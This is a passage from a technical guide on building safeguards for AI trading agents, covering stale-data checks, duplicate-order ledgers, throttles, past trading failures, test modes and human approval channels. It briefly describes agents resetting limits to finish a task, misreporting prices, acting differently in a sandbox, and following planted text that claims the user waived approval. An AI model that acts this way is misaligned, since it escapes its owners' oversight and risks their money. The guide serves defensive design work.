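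The quote in the example was 20 seconds old when the model decided. If a person then takes five minutes to approve the order, it is 320 seconds old when the gate releases the order. The gate should limit both ages, because the first affects the quality of the model's decision and the second includes any delay afterwards. Just before it sends the order, it should fetch a new price and run three tests:

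1. Is the new price itself recent enough?
2. Is the order's limit within the collar around the new price?
3. Has the market moved by more than a set amount since the quote that the model used?

The third test catches orders that the collar misses. Suppose the agent had instead bid $49.50, to buy on a small dip. That bid is 1.2% above $48.90, so it passes the 2% collar, even though the market has fallen by 2.2% since the model read the quote.

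For this test, the gate needs to know which quote the model used. The easiest way is for the gate to supply the quotes and record them, since a model may misreport a price or time. Wang and colleagues' prediction-market agent similarly saves a timestamped snapshot of the markets before the model forecasts, and its code rejects orders based on a stale snapshot.

A time limit on approval only partly substitutes for checking the age of market data. Wang and Saxena explain that at the US broker tastytrade, an agent first submits a trial version of its order and receives a token that it must use within 60 seconds. This limits the delay between the trial and the order, but the quote the model used may already have been old at the trial.

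### Telling a dead feed from a quiet stock

If a stock's quote hasn't changed for three minutes, the feed may have failed or there may have been nothing to report. A simple age limit applies in both cases, so it would block many orders in thinly traded stocks.

Many feeds send heartbeats, short messages at regular intervals even when no prices change, which help distinguish a quiet market from a failed feed. If the feed sends one every second and the gate has received none for three seconds, the gate should treat the feed as dead. If the heartbeats are arriving on time, an old quote may still be the current one.

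The feed gives each message a sequence number, so the gate can also detect missing messages. If it receives message 1,041 and then 1,043, it has missed one that might have contained a new price for the stock. The gate should request a full update before trading.

A feed can also keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped sending new prices. The gate can detect this by watching a heavily traded instrument, such as a large index fund. If that fund's quote hasn't changed for a minute in the middle of the trading day, the feed is probably broken. The same check helps when a broker's interface only answers individual requests and sends no heartbeats.

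Every test of a quote's age depends on the gate's clock. The gate subtracts the exchange's timestamp from its own time, so if its clock is three seconds slow, a quote that is four seconds old appears to be one second old and passes a two-second limit. If the clock is three seconds fast, the gate rejects every quote. A slow clock can also produce a negative age, which passes any check that only tests whether the age is below two seconds, so the gate should treat a clearly negative age as a fault.

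A builder can reduce these errors by synchronising the clock over the internet, then shorten the age limit to allow for any remaining error. If the clock may be off by half a second, a two-second limit should become 1.5 seconds. To measure how long the model took, the gate should use the computer's monotonic clock, which counts elapsed time and never jumps when the computer corrects the date or time.

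### Comparing sources and recalculating figures

FIA recommends checking whether market data is plausible, using the time since the last update, the previous price, the spread and the deviation from an average. If the data looks wrong, the system should raise an alert and block orders while someone investigates.

A second price source can reveal errors that look plausible. The gate compares the two prices and blocks the trade if they differ by more than a set amount. The quotes should be from the same moment, or a normal price move will look like a disagreement. Two sources can't show which price is wrong, but with three the gate can use the middle price.

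The sources also need to be independent. Two websites that used the combined feed would both have shown Berkshire trading at $185.10. Wang and Saxena scored 26 options systems, and none of them cross-checks its market data.

Options agents also rely on figures calculated from prices, such as implied volatility, the volatility at which a pricing model reproduces an option's market price. Agents use it to judge whether an option is cheap. The figure may be old or wrong, or an attacker may have altered it. Wang and Saxena recommend recalculating it from the option's bid and ask, but only 3 of the 26 systems calculate such figures from a pricing model.

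For example, a call with a strike of $100 and 30 days to expiry, on a stock trading at $100, might have a bid of $3.30 and an ask of $3.50. Ignoring interest and dividends, the standard Black–Scholes model gives an implied volatility of 29% at the bid and 31% at the ask. If a tool has given the agent a figure of 20%, the option will look much cheaper than it is, and the gate should reject that figure.

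The recalculation also needs a current share price. If the stock has in fact risen to $102 and the option quotes are up to date, the implied volatility is about 20%, and the gate's figure of 30% is wrong.

### What to do when a check fails

The gate can reject the order, give the model fresh data and ask again, or change the price itself.

Rejecting a buy order is the safest choice and usually results only in a missed opportunity, but rejecting a sell order may leave the account holding a falling stock.

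Asking the model again suits the $48.90 example, because the model can look for why the price fell and may decide not to buy. But if it takes another 20 seconds, its new order may be stale too. In a fast market this cycle could repeat indefinitely, so the gate should allow perhaps two attempts before rejecting the order. It should also give the model the new price and ask for a new decision, because a model told only to correct its limit may never reconsider the trade.

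Repricing is the fastest option. The gate could lower the limit from $50.00 to $48.95 and send the order at once. But it would then be buying a stock that had just fallen sharply, using model output from before the fall. A gate should therefore reprice only after small moves, and only in the direction that protects the account. For a buy order, that means lowering the limit, because raising it could make the account pay more than the model's original limit allowed.

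## Preventing duplicate and runaway orders

An order can pass every check on size, price and data and still duplicate one the account has already placed. Automated trading had this problem long before language models, and the usual remedy is to give each order an identifier so that the broker can recognise a repeat. This works less well with a language model, because when it tries again it may submit a different order for the same trade.

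### How one order becomes several

Suppose an agent submits an order to buy 100 shares. The gate sends it to the broker and waits five seconds for a reply. The order fills, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the gate. The gate can't distinguish this from an order that never arrived, so it resends the order under a new identifier, and the broker treats it as a new order. If the same thing happens to the first two retries and the third is filled and confirmed, the account has bought 400 shares, but the gate has a confirmation for only 100.

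Many network libraries also resend failed requests automatically, without the model's involvement. These retries multiply the model's own. If the library makes up to four attempts per call and the model makes three calls, one intended order can become 12.

A restart can also cause duplicate orders. Many programs keep outgoing orders in a queue and remove each one when the broker confirms it. If the program crashes after sending an order but before removing it, it will send the order again when it restarts.

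Two agents can act on the same signal. If both read that a company has raised its profit forecast and each buys 100 shares, the account holds twice what the user wanted, even though neither agent placed the same order twice.

A model can also lose track of the orders it has placed. Agent software often summarises long conversations to fit them in the context window, and the summary may leave out a trade. An agent that runs every hour may start each run with no memory of the last one. Or the model may have the record but not rely on it, for example because it takes NinjaTrader's "failed" status to mean that the order did not go through.

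### Recording the intent before sending

The gate can prevent most of these duplicates with four steps, in this order:

1. It records the intent. Before sending anything, it saves the account, instrument, side and quantity to disk, along with the instruction or signal behind the trade. After a crash, this record shows which orders may already be at the broker.
2. It creates an idempotency key for the order, saves it in the same record and uses it for every attempt. The model should not supply the key, because it might make up a new one each time.
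3. If the broker doesn't reply in time, the gate asks the broker whether it has an order with that key. The query should cover filled and cancelled orders as well as open ones.
4. It reconciles its record with the broker's orders, fills and positions. Only if the broker has no trace of the order does the gate send it again, under the same key.

In the example, the query after the first timeout finds a filled order for 100 shares. The gate reports the fill to the agent and does not resend the order.

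The key has to come from the intent rather than from the order's contents. If the gate calculated it from the instrument, side, quantity and price, lowering the limit by a cent before a retry would change the key, and the broker could not recognise the repeat. The broker might also refuse an order for another 100 shares that the user wanted at the same price that afternoon, because its key would match the first order's. A better key numbers the intents and the orders under them, such as 20261207-17-1 for the first order under the 17th intent of 7 December. A retry keeps that key. To change the price, the gate first has to establish what happened to order 1, and then it can send order 2.

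tastytrade's *Idempotency & retries* sets out much the same procedure for the broker's customers and treats an order as safe to resend if the query doesn't find it. That is slightly optimistic, because the first copy may still be on its way. A cautious gate would wait a few seconds and query again before resending.

tastytrade also advises customers to limit the number of retries and wait longer before each one, with some random variation so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. Most errors that blame the request itself, such as an invalid quantity, do not justify a retry at all. Before repeating a cancellation or a change, the program should fetch the order's current status, because the order may have filled in the meantime.

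Many exchanges provide a drop copy, a near-real-time report of a trading firm's activity that is separate from the connection it trades through. FIA recommends that firms frequently compare the drop copy with their own records to detect errors early. Retail customers usually have only the broker's list of orders and positions to check against.

### How the FIX protocol handles repeats

FIX (Financial Information eXchange) is a messaging protocol that institutions, brokers and exchanges use to send orders. It distinguishes a lost message from an unanswered order.

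FIX numbers every message. If message 57 goes missing, the receiver requests it again, and the sender retransmits it as number 57, flagged as a possible duplicate. A receiver that has already processed number 57 ignores the copy. But this numbering cannot detect a second copy of an order that arrives as message 58. FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* leaves detecting those duplicates to the trading applications at each end.

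A developer in the forum thread *PossResend in Fix 4.2* gives the example of an order that the broker has not acknowledged after 10 seconds. The message probably arrived, but the broker's order system may have lost it. Sending a new order would be dangerous because both could fill. The sender instead repeats the order with the same client order identifier (ClOrdID in FIX) and sets the PossResend flag.

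The broker then looks up the identifier. Under FIX Trading Community's *Business Area* (2023), the broker should reply with the order's status if it already has the order, and otherwise process it as new. It should also consider comparing the side, symbol and quantity, in case the sender accidentally used one identifier for two different orders. The sender can also request the status of an order without resending it, or of a whole group of orders, which is useful after a restart.

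A ClOrdID has to be unique only within a trading day. FIX Trading Community therefore advises firms whose orders last several days to include the date in the ID, as the key above does.

When a receiver asks for missing messages, FIX also lets the sender skip orders that have become too old instead of replaying them. The sender then sends a message that closes the gap in the numbering. Cboe gives its members similar advice because the market may have changed since the original order. After a restart, the gate should reconcile every unfinished order with the broker. Any order that was never sent should go through all the gate's checks again, including those on the age of the data.

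### What brokers do with a repeated identifier

Outside FIX, brokers and trading platforms set their own rules, so a builder cannot assume that a repeated identifier will stop a second order. The table compares tastytrade with four other platforms, using Coinbase's *Create Order*, CQG's *Order IDs*, BitGo's *Place Order* and Binance's *Trading endpoints*. CQG sells trading software and offers a FIX connection, while Coinbase, BitGo and Binance deal in cryptocurrency.

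| Platform | Response to a second order with the same identifier |
|---|---|
| Coinbase | Creates no new order and returns the original |
| CQG | Rejects the second order |
| BitGo | Treats it as a retry on a streaming connection, but returns an error on its ordinary web interface |
| Binance | Rejects it while the first order is open, but accepts it once the first has filled |
| tastytrade | Accepts it and places a second order |

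Binance's rule often does not stop the gate from duplicating a market order. Such an order usually fills at once, so its identifier is free again by the time the gate retries five seconds later, and the second order goes through. In the forum thread *How is exclude duplicate order execution by API?*, a developer reports getting unintended duplicates because Binance accepted the same identifier twice.

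At tastytrade, the identifier only helps the gate find an order it has already sent, so the gate must query for the order after a timeout. This query is good practice on the other platforms too. For example, if Coinbase returns an existing order, the gate should compare it with the order it was trying to place. Otherwise, an agent that reused an old identifier for a new trade could treat the old order as the new one.

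Alpaca, a broker whose customers trade mainly through software, accepts idempotency keys on some requests. According to its *Standardized Idempotency-Key documentation on idempotent endpoints* (2026), repeating a request with the same key returns the original result, but using the key for a different request returns an error. The supported requests listed there include locating shares to borrow, but not placing an order. For orders, Alpaca's *Placing Orders* describes a separate identifier that the customer can choose and later use to look up the order. If the customer leaves it out, Alpaca generates one, but this is little use after a timeout because the customer never received the reply containing it.

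### When the model changes the order

When an order times out, a conventional program normally retries the same order, but a model may change its plan. For example, after an order for 100 shares times out, it might submit two orders of 50 to improve the chance of a fill. If the first order had in fact filled, the two new ones would bring the account to 200 shares.

None of the defences above catches this if the gate treats each proposal as a new intent. The two orders for 50 shares have new keys, and a check for identical orders doesn't match either of them to the order for 100. It might block the second order for 50 as a copy of the first, but the account would still have 150 shares.

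After a trial order, tastytrade gives the agent a token that works only once and only for the order tested, which stops software from replaying the same call. But if a model changes its plan and places 50 orders, it will run a new trial for each one and get a valid token each time.

What does catch the changed order is a ledger that compares the quantity the user intended with the quantity the account has bought or might still buy. For each intent, let *Q* be the intended quantity, *F* the quantity filled, *W* the quantity in working orders, and *U* the quantity in orders whose outcome is unknown. A new order for quantity *q* passes only if:

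*F* + *W* + *U* + *q* ≤ *Q*

This resembles the running total for child orders, but it also counts orders that might not exist. The table shows how the ledger changes in a case where the original order had only partly filled.

| Event | *F* | *W* | *U* | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate records an intent to buy 100 shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| It sends the order, which times out | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
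| The agent proposes to buy 50, and the gate rejects the order | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The broker's records show 60 shares filled and 40 working | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent cancels the rest, and the broker confirms it | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The agent proposes to buy 40, and the gate sends the order | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In FIX, an active order's total quantity equals the quantity filled plus the quantity remaining, so an order for 100 shares with 60 filled should have 40 remaining. If the broker's two figures add up to only 90, the gate needs to account for the other 10 shares before allowing another order. It also needs to count the 40 remaining shares as working while the order's status is "pending cancel", because that status means only that the broker has received the request to cancel.

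The ledger works only if the model cannot open new intents on its own. If the agent can record a second intent to buy 100 shares, a duplicate order gets a new allowance and passes. Intents should therefore come from outside the model, for example from a user's instruction or a scheduled run. When several agents trade on the same news, the gate can attach one intent to the news event and count all their orders against it.

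Alternatively, the agent can propose a target position instead of an order. If the account holds 300 shares and the agent submits a target of 400, the gate calculates an order for 100. If the agent submits 400 again, the gate calculates that no order is needed, provided it counts working orders and orders whose status is unknown. This makes most repeats harmless. But an agent with no record of its purchase might look up the position, find 400 shares and submit a target of 500, so the builder still needs a ledger or a position cap.

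### Repeats that the user wanted

A duplicate check can block a legitimate order. Many gates reject an order if it matches the instrument, side and quantity of one from the last minute or so. A longer window catches more duplicates but also blocks more intentional repeats, such as a second purchase after the first went well.

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to reject orders that appear to be duplicates, but a broker often has to judge from the orders alone. A gate with a ledger can match each order to the instruction behind it. If the user says "buy another 100", the gate opens a second intent and lets the order through, even if it is identical to the first and arrives ten seconds later. If the agent repeats the order without a new instruction, the gate rejects it.

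A user's instruction may be a duplicate because the user tapped a button twice or the app resent the message. Giving each message its own identifier catches the resent copy but not the second tap. When two identical instructions arrive a few seconds apart, a soft block makes sense, but the system should ask the user, not the model, whether the second was intended, because only the user knows.

### Limits on messages and repeated trades

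A ledger is of little use when an agent trades without specific instructions, because there may be no intended quantity to compare its orders with. A fault in the gate can also disable the ledger. Two simpler limits restrict how much a runaway system can do, regardless of what caused the problem.

The first control is a message throttle, like the maximum message limits in RTS 6. Exchanges also use throttles to protect their own systems. For an agent, the throttle can be very tight. An agent that takes 20 seconds over each decision and places one order at a time cannot send more than three orders a minute. If the gate receives 50 in a minute, something is probably repeating the calls. FIA says a throttle should never reject a cancellation, because that could leave unwanted orders in the market. If a looping agent keeps cancelling and replacing an order, the gate should let the cancellations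 through and stop the replacements.

A throttle doesn't stop a loop that sends orders slowly. An agent that buys $2,000 of a stock every minute will buy $780,000 in a 6.5-hour trading day unless another cap stops it. The second limit therefore counts repeated executions, however far apart they are. FIA defines it as the maximum number of times a strategy or an identical order can fill and re-enter the market without human intervention. FIA recommends that the trader set the number, because the right one depends on the strategy.

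Under RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), only a designated member of staff may turn the system back on after this limit has disabled it. For an agent at home, that would be the account's owner. The agent must not have a tool that resets the count, because it may use the tool to finish its task. The owner should also receive a list of recent orders, because turning the system back on without finding the cause restarts the loop.

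Deciding what counts as a repeat is harder. An agent might buy 100 shares, then 95, then 102, with a different reason each time. A limit on identical orders would never trigger, so the gate should count all orders in the same instrument and direction since a person last reviewed them. It should count each order when sending it, because confirmations may arrive too late to stop a fast loop. RTS 6 requires the same timing for firms' limits on order size and messages.

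ESMA lets firms omit this control for strategies with no pre-set repeated execution, if they justify doing so. This exception seems a poor fit for language-model agents. A firm could argue that an agent qualifies because nobody programmed it to repeat anything, but the agent can still get into a loop.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million shows how quickly repeated orders can do damage. The SEC traced the loss to SMARS, Knight's order router. Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was starting on 1 August 2012.

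The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg no longer counted executed shares, so it could not stop when a parent order was full, and nobody had found this out.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to. The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

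The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when orders for pre-market trading reached SMARS. One of Knight's internal systems began e-mailing staff about SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted.

After the open, the eighth server began working on the 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, for an average total of nearly 19,000 per customer order. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

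Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account at the open, but the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring tool fell behind under the load and produced inaccurate reports. Technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well, which made the problem worse. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

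Idempotency keys would probably not have helped, because SMARS was generating new child orders rather than resending old ones. Knight had a price control that kept limit prices within 9.5% of the best quote, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these 212 had. Even if it had applied, most of the child orders might have passed, because the main problem was that there were far too many of them.

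According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event, as could a procedure for monitoring the e-mails. But these measures would have caught only this fault or ones like it. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control works like the ledger and would have blocked the first child order that exceeded its parent, regardless of which fault caused it.

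Limiting the number of child orders per parent order would have worked almost as well, because a small customer order should not need thousands of child orders. A single message limit for all of SMARS would have been harder to set, since the system normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed US stocks.

Connecting Knight's $2 million account limit to order entry could also have stopped the orders almost immediately, because the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average.

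## Separating test, approval and live trading

Knight discovered the fault in its eighth server only when customers' orders reached it. Mode gating is meant to reveal such faults earlier, while orders still go to a simulator or to a person for approval. Agents need it because nobody can predict from a prompt which orders a model will propose, so builders have to observe the agent's behavior, preferably before it trades real money.

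### The six modes

| Mode | What happens to an order | What this can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | A simulator fills it at historical prices | Unreadable replies, arithmetic errors, behaviour in past crashes | Real fills, or how the model judges events it has never read about |
| Paper trading | A simulator fills it at current prices | Reactions to fresh news, recovery after a restart | Real fills and market impact |
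| Live data, orders withheld | The gate checks and records it but does not send it | Data delays, problems with the real account's data, how often the gate refuses | Any fills at all |
| Human approval | The broker receives it if a person approves | Real fills, and which orders a person refuses | How the agent trades without a reviewer |
| Live, tight caps | The broker receives it if it is very small | Fees, partial fills, unattended behaviour | Market impact at full size, rare faults |
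| Live, full limits | The broker receives it if it passes the gate | Market impact at full size | Faults that have not happened yet |

Replay is less reliable for language models because they may remember how a stock did in the period being replayed. If a model was trained on text from mid-2026, a profit in a replay of March 2026 proves little. Replaying dates after the training data ends gives more credible results. But replay is the easiest way to test an agent in a crash, because the builder chooses the period. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade with their own money, found that some firms picked stressful periods and added new ones as they occurred. Other firms tested too narrow a range of scenarios.

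Paper trading often overstates an agent's performance. Suppose the agent bids $49.90 for 200 shares, and the price touches $49.90 and then rises. A simple simulator counts the order as filled. On a real exchange, earlier orders at that price are filled first, so the agent might have bought nothing. If the price had kept falling, the real order would have filled too. The simulator's extra fills are therefore mostly good trades that the agent would have missed in live trading.

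A broker's test environment may also lack features the agent needs. According to tastytrade's *MCP Server*, the company's sandbox cannot supply quote snapshots, and it clears all trades and positions every 24 hours. A builder can use it to test whether the agent's orders are valid, but not to test a plan to hold shares for a week.

If the gate withholds an order for 200 shares, the agent may propose it again an hour later because the broker's data will show no purchase. The gate can keep its own record of what the account would hold, but then it has to estimate the fills, as a simulator does. If the broker offers a dry run, the gate can at least check whether the broker would accept the order. NinjaTrader has a tool that runs the same permission and risk checks as a real order and returns the projected margin and estimated fees, without creating an order.

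The FCA found that firms sent small pilot orders as their first live trades and examined them closely. A retail customer can do this with a separate account. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an agent can read all of a customer's accounts but trade only in its own. If that account holds $500 and the agent can only buy shares without borrowing, the agent can't lose more than $500 even if the gate fails.

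### How to enforce a mode

Instructing the model to stay in a mode is the weakest way to enforce it. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* tells agents to stay in the sandbox until they have verified the whole process, and says that trading real money requires explicit human approval. A model that overlooks these instructions can still trade real money if it has a live credential.

A setting in the software is stronger, provided the agent can't edit it. One setting in tastytrade's server selects the sandbox or live trading, and another withholds all 14 tools that can change anything. But users can still trade live by mistake. If the first setting is left unset, the server trades live. tastytrade chose this default because the sandbox has no quotes, and it expected users would learn to override a sandbox default without reading why it was there. A separate setting for the server's address takes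 priority, so a user who selects the sandbox but leaves a live address in place also trades live.

Separate credentials protect against both mistakes. tastytrade's live system does not accept sandbox credentials, so if a test machine holds only those, a wrong setting causes a failed login instead of a live trade. But the error message doesn't show the cause, and a user in a hurry might respond by pasting in the live credentials. It is safer to keep the live credentials on a different machine, with the live gate.

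Credentials help less when the gate withholds orders, because the agent needs data from the live account. Ideally, the agent would have a credential that can read the account but not trade. If the broker doesn't issue one, the builder has to rely on a setting to withhold orders.

The gate should send an order to the market only if the mode is explicitly set to live, and should block it if the value is missing, misspelt or unreadable. On tastytrade's server, a misspelt value such as "sandbx" leads to the sandbox, but misspelling the name of the setting in effect leaves it unset, and the server trades live. A platform that connects agents to Robinhood has a safer default. According to FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, a live run on a server with the default configuration does everything except send the orders.

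tastytrade's server also reports the current environment to the agent at the start and with every order result. This gives the user a record of where each order went. The drawback is that a model may trade differently if it knows the money isn't real, which would make the test less informative.

### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Goldman Sachs had a system for matching customers' options orders with "axes", its own provisional indications of interest in trading. The system was supposed to send an axe to an exchange only after pairing it with a customer's order.

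According to the SEC (2015), the firm had just introduced new software for this matching when a configuration error turned the provisional orders into live ones, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. A price of $1 is far off for most options. Selling a $5 option for $1, for example, loses $400 per contract.

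Goldman had two controls that could have limited the damage. One was a price check, but its limits before the open were unreasonably wide. The SEC found that price bands like those the firm used during regular hours would have intercepted thousands of the orders. The other was a set of circuit breakers that blocked outgoing messages when there were too many. These worked, but staff repeatedly lifted the blocks, and the employees responsible did not fully understand the policy on when they could do so.

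SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the SEC's June 2015 order, adds that Goldman noticed the problem before the open and began cancelling orders but did not finish in time. Within minutes of the open, about 1.5 million contracts covering 150 million shares had traded. The firm faced a possible loss of $500 million, which fell to about $38 million after the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

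A mode gate at the last step before the exchange could have held all of these orders, but only if it refused any axis without a paired customer order and checked for that pairing in a record the faulty router could not change. Separate credentials would not have been enough, because the system needed a live connection for the orders it had paired. A label marking each order as provisional would have been unreliable, because the error changed the status of the orders themselves.

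An agent's drafts awaiting approval are also provisional orders. If the gate sends everything except orders marked "draft", a fault that removes the mark will release all the drafts. The gate should instead require a valid approval for each order it sends.

The SEC also found that Goldman's written policies on software changes omitted several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident. A trial of the new software on a few options might have produced a handful of $1 orders instead of 16,000.

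### When to move up a mode

The builder should write down the conditions for moving up before the test starts, because it is tempting to relax them after a profitable week. For a small account, reasonable conditions might be:

- **Replay to paper trading:** the gate gives the expected result on every order with a known answer, and an unreadable reply never produces an order.
- **Paper trading to withheld orders:** the gate's record of positions matches the simulator's for two weeks, including after a forced restart.
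- **Withheld orders to human approval:** the builder can explain every order the gate refused.
- **Human approval to tight caps:** the reviewer has found no seriously wrong order among the last 300.
- **Tight caps to full limits:** real fills are close to what the agent expected, and the caps rise in steps, with a pause at each one.

The figure of 300 comes from a rule of thumb in statistics. If *n* independent orders include no bad ones, we can have 95% confidence that the true rate of bad orders is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 1% after 300 good orders, but 10% after only 30. Even at a 1% rate, an agent that places ten orders a day would place a bad one every ten days on average, so the caps have to keep the loss from such an order affordable.

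The rule also assumes that future orders will resemble past ones. Three hundred good orders in a calm month are little guide to how an agent would trade in a crash. An agent that trades once a day would also take over a year to place that many. Replays can add cases faster, but they are weaker evidence.

Profit is a poor criterion for moving a trading agent to the next stage. An agent can make money from a few lucky trades despite placing many bad orders, and it can lose money while obeying every instruction.

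### Which changes should send an agent back

A test applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. ESMA expects firms to retest after each material change, meaning one that could affect how an algorithm or strategy behaves, how risky it is or whether it still complies with the rules. Firms must timestamp, approve and record these changes. ESMA lists six types of change after which a firm should consider retesting. It does not mention prompts or language model updates, so the examples and responses below are one interpretation.

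| ESMA's type of change | Example in a trading agent | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | An edited prompt | Replay, then human approval |
| Execution behaviour | Permission to use market orders | Paper trading, then tight caps |
| Scope | Options tools for an agent tested on stocks | Start again from replay |
| Risk controls | A higher position cap | Test the gate, then raise the cap in steps |
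| External dependencies | A new model version, data feed or tool | Replay, then withhold orders |
| Adaptive capabilities | Further training of the model | Replay, then withhold orders |

Read literally, the definition covers almost any change to an agent, because even rewording a sentence in the prompt may alter the model's behaviour. A full retest after every edit would be excessive for most accounts. It takes less work to run a fixed set of replays after every change, and return the agent to an earlier stage if its orders differ noticeably or the change is a riskier type.

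ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one without anyone testing the result. If ten edits to a prompt each increase the agent's average order size by 5%, the average order ends up 63% larger. The builder should therefore compare each new version with the last fully tested version, not with the one immediately before it.

The FCA found that some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and that some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests. Relying on the vendor's tests would be a mistake with a language model, because the vendor has not tested it with the builder's prompt, tools and account.

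A builder can reduce the disruption by keeping the old version live while the new one runs on the same data with its orders withheld. If the old version is no longer available, returning to an earlier stage is harder because the account may hold positions that someone has to manage. Switching to paper trading would leave those positions unmanaged, so it is usually better to require human approval, which still lets the agent propose sales.

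Some events justify moving the agent back to an earlier stage even if nobody has changed anything. Examples are a position at the broker that doesn't match the gate's records, or a series of refusals with no obvious cause. The gate should make this move automatically, but only a person should be able to reverse it.

### Updates that nobody announces

AI companies often offer a model under both a general name, which always points to the latest version, and dated names for particular versions. An agent that uses the general name can change overnight. The builder should use a dated name where possible, and the software should log the version the AI company reports with each reply. If the version is new or missing, the gate should require approval before sending live orders.

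A service may change while its version name stays the same. A builder can check for this by running the same replays every day. Suppose an agent normally buys in 60 of 100 runs of one scenario. A result of 57 is within normal variation, but 35 is not, since a gap of 25 between two sets of 100 runs would rarely happen by chance. After a result like 35, the gate can require human approval again while the builder investigates.

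Brokers can also change the tools they offer agents. According to an early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, customers' agents could buy only stocks, but the company promised more. Finder later reported that agents could also place options and crypto orders. An agent tested only on stocks might therefore have gained the ability to trade options without any action by its owner. Each time the gate connects, it can compare the broker's list of tools with a saved copy and return to an earlier stage if a name, description or parameter has changed. The gate's list of permitted instruments would also block the new types of order.

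### How an approval should work

Wang and Saxena recommend that a confirmation travel through a channel the agent does not control, apply only to the exact order, and show the maximum loss as the broker calculates it. It should also expire. A gate can do all this in five steps:

1. It runs its checks first, so that the reviewer never has to consider an order the gate would refuse anyway.
2. It calculates the worst-case loss and a digest, a short code computed from every field of the order. If anyone changes the quantity from 100 to 1,000, the digest changes.
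3. It sends a ticket to an app on the reviewer's phone. The ticket contains the order, its value, the worst-case loss and the user's original instruction. The gate writes the ticket itself, because a model's explanation can make a bad order sound reasonable.
4. The reviewer approves or refuses. The app returns the decision with the digest, in a form that the agent can't forge. If there is no answer within two minutes, the order expires.
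5. The gate recalculates the digest, confirms that nobody has used this approval before, and repeats its checks with a fresh price before sending the order.

The most common mistake is to ask for approval in the chat. If the agent writes "Shall I go ahead?" and then decides whether the reply means yes, the approval requirement is only an instruction to the model. E-mail has the same weakness if the agent can read and send messages from the user's account.

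### How five brokers confirm orders

The brokers' documented designs differ in whether a person has to approve an order and in how much an approved order can lose. The details for Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and Alpaca come from Wang and Saxena.

| Broker | Step before an agent's order goes live | Can the agent clear it alone? | Largest possible loss on options |
|---|---|---|---|
| tastytrade | The agent tests the order and submits the token it receives | Yes | Unlimited, if the account may sell uncovered options |
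| Robinhood | The customer reviews the order, but can waive this | Yes, after a waiver | Limited, though the account may have to buy shares |
| Interactive Brokers | The customer reviews and submits each draft in the broker's own AI Instructions tab | No | Unlimited at options level 4 |
| TradeStation | The customer approves every order | No, according to the broker | Unlimited, if the account may sell uncovered options |
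| Alpaca | None | There is nothing to clear | Limited, because Alpaca rejects uncovered options |

At tastytrade, an AI agent may be able to place orders without any human step once the user has granted it permission for the future. According to tastytrade's announcement, the AI application asks for permission the first time it uses each tool, and the user can grant this once or for the future. Placing or changing an order also needs a separate confirmation, which a user could easily assume comes from a person. In the server's documentation, that confirmation is the token, which the agent gets from its own dry run.

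The token is well designed. It is tied to a digest of the order and its destination, so an agent can't test an order for one share and submit one for a thousand. If the server sent the token to the customer's phone instead of the agent, the design would meet most of Wang and Saxena's requirements, though a person might need longer than the 60 seconds the token lasts.

Cancellations need no token, which is usually right. But an agent can cancel an order meant to limit a loss, so the gate should at least alert the user when that happens.

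Robinhood's design has changed since its launch. In May, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview trades "when appropriate", while customers could choose to approve every credit card purchase. Robinhood warns on its support pages that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to. The current product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists trade approvals that are on by default, but doesn't make clear whether they cover outside agents as well as Robinhood's own. If an outside agent decides for itself whether the customer has waived approval, planted text claiming a waiver might be enough to make it place an order without approval.

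Interactive Brokers has the strongest documented approval channel of the five, because the customer submits the order on the broker's own pages. An agent that controls a browser already logged in to the account might still be able to submit the order itself. TradeStation states that no trade goes ahead without the customer's explicit approval, but it has not published the tool's schema or code, so outsiders can't check how it enforces this.

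Alpaca does nearly the opposite of these two. Its server sends options orders without confirmation, but its brokerage rejects any that could lose an unlimited amount. This rejection seems more useful than a confirmation step for an agent that runs unattended.

### What a reviewer adds

Most of the systems Wang and Saxena scored can trade without a mandatory human step, so requiring approval would add a check to many agents. Approval helps mainly because users know what they wanted and can spot an order that doesn't match. If the ticket reads "You asked for $2,000 of stock. This order is for 2,000 shares, about $100,000", almost anyone would refuse it.

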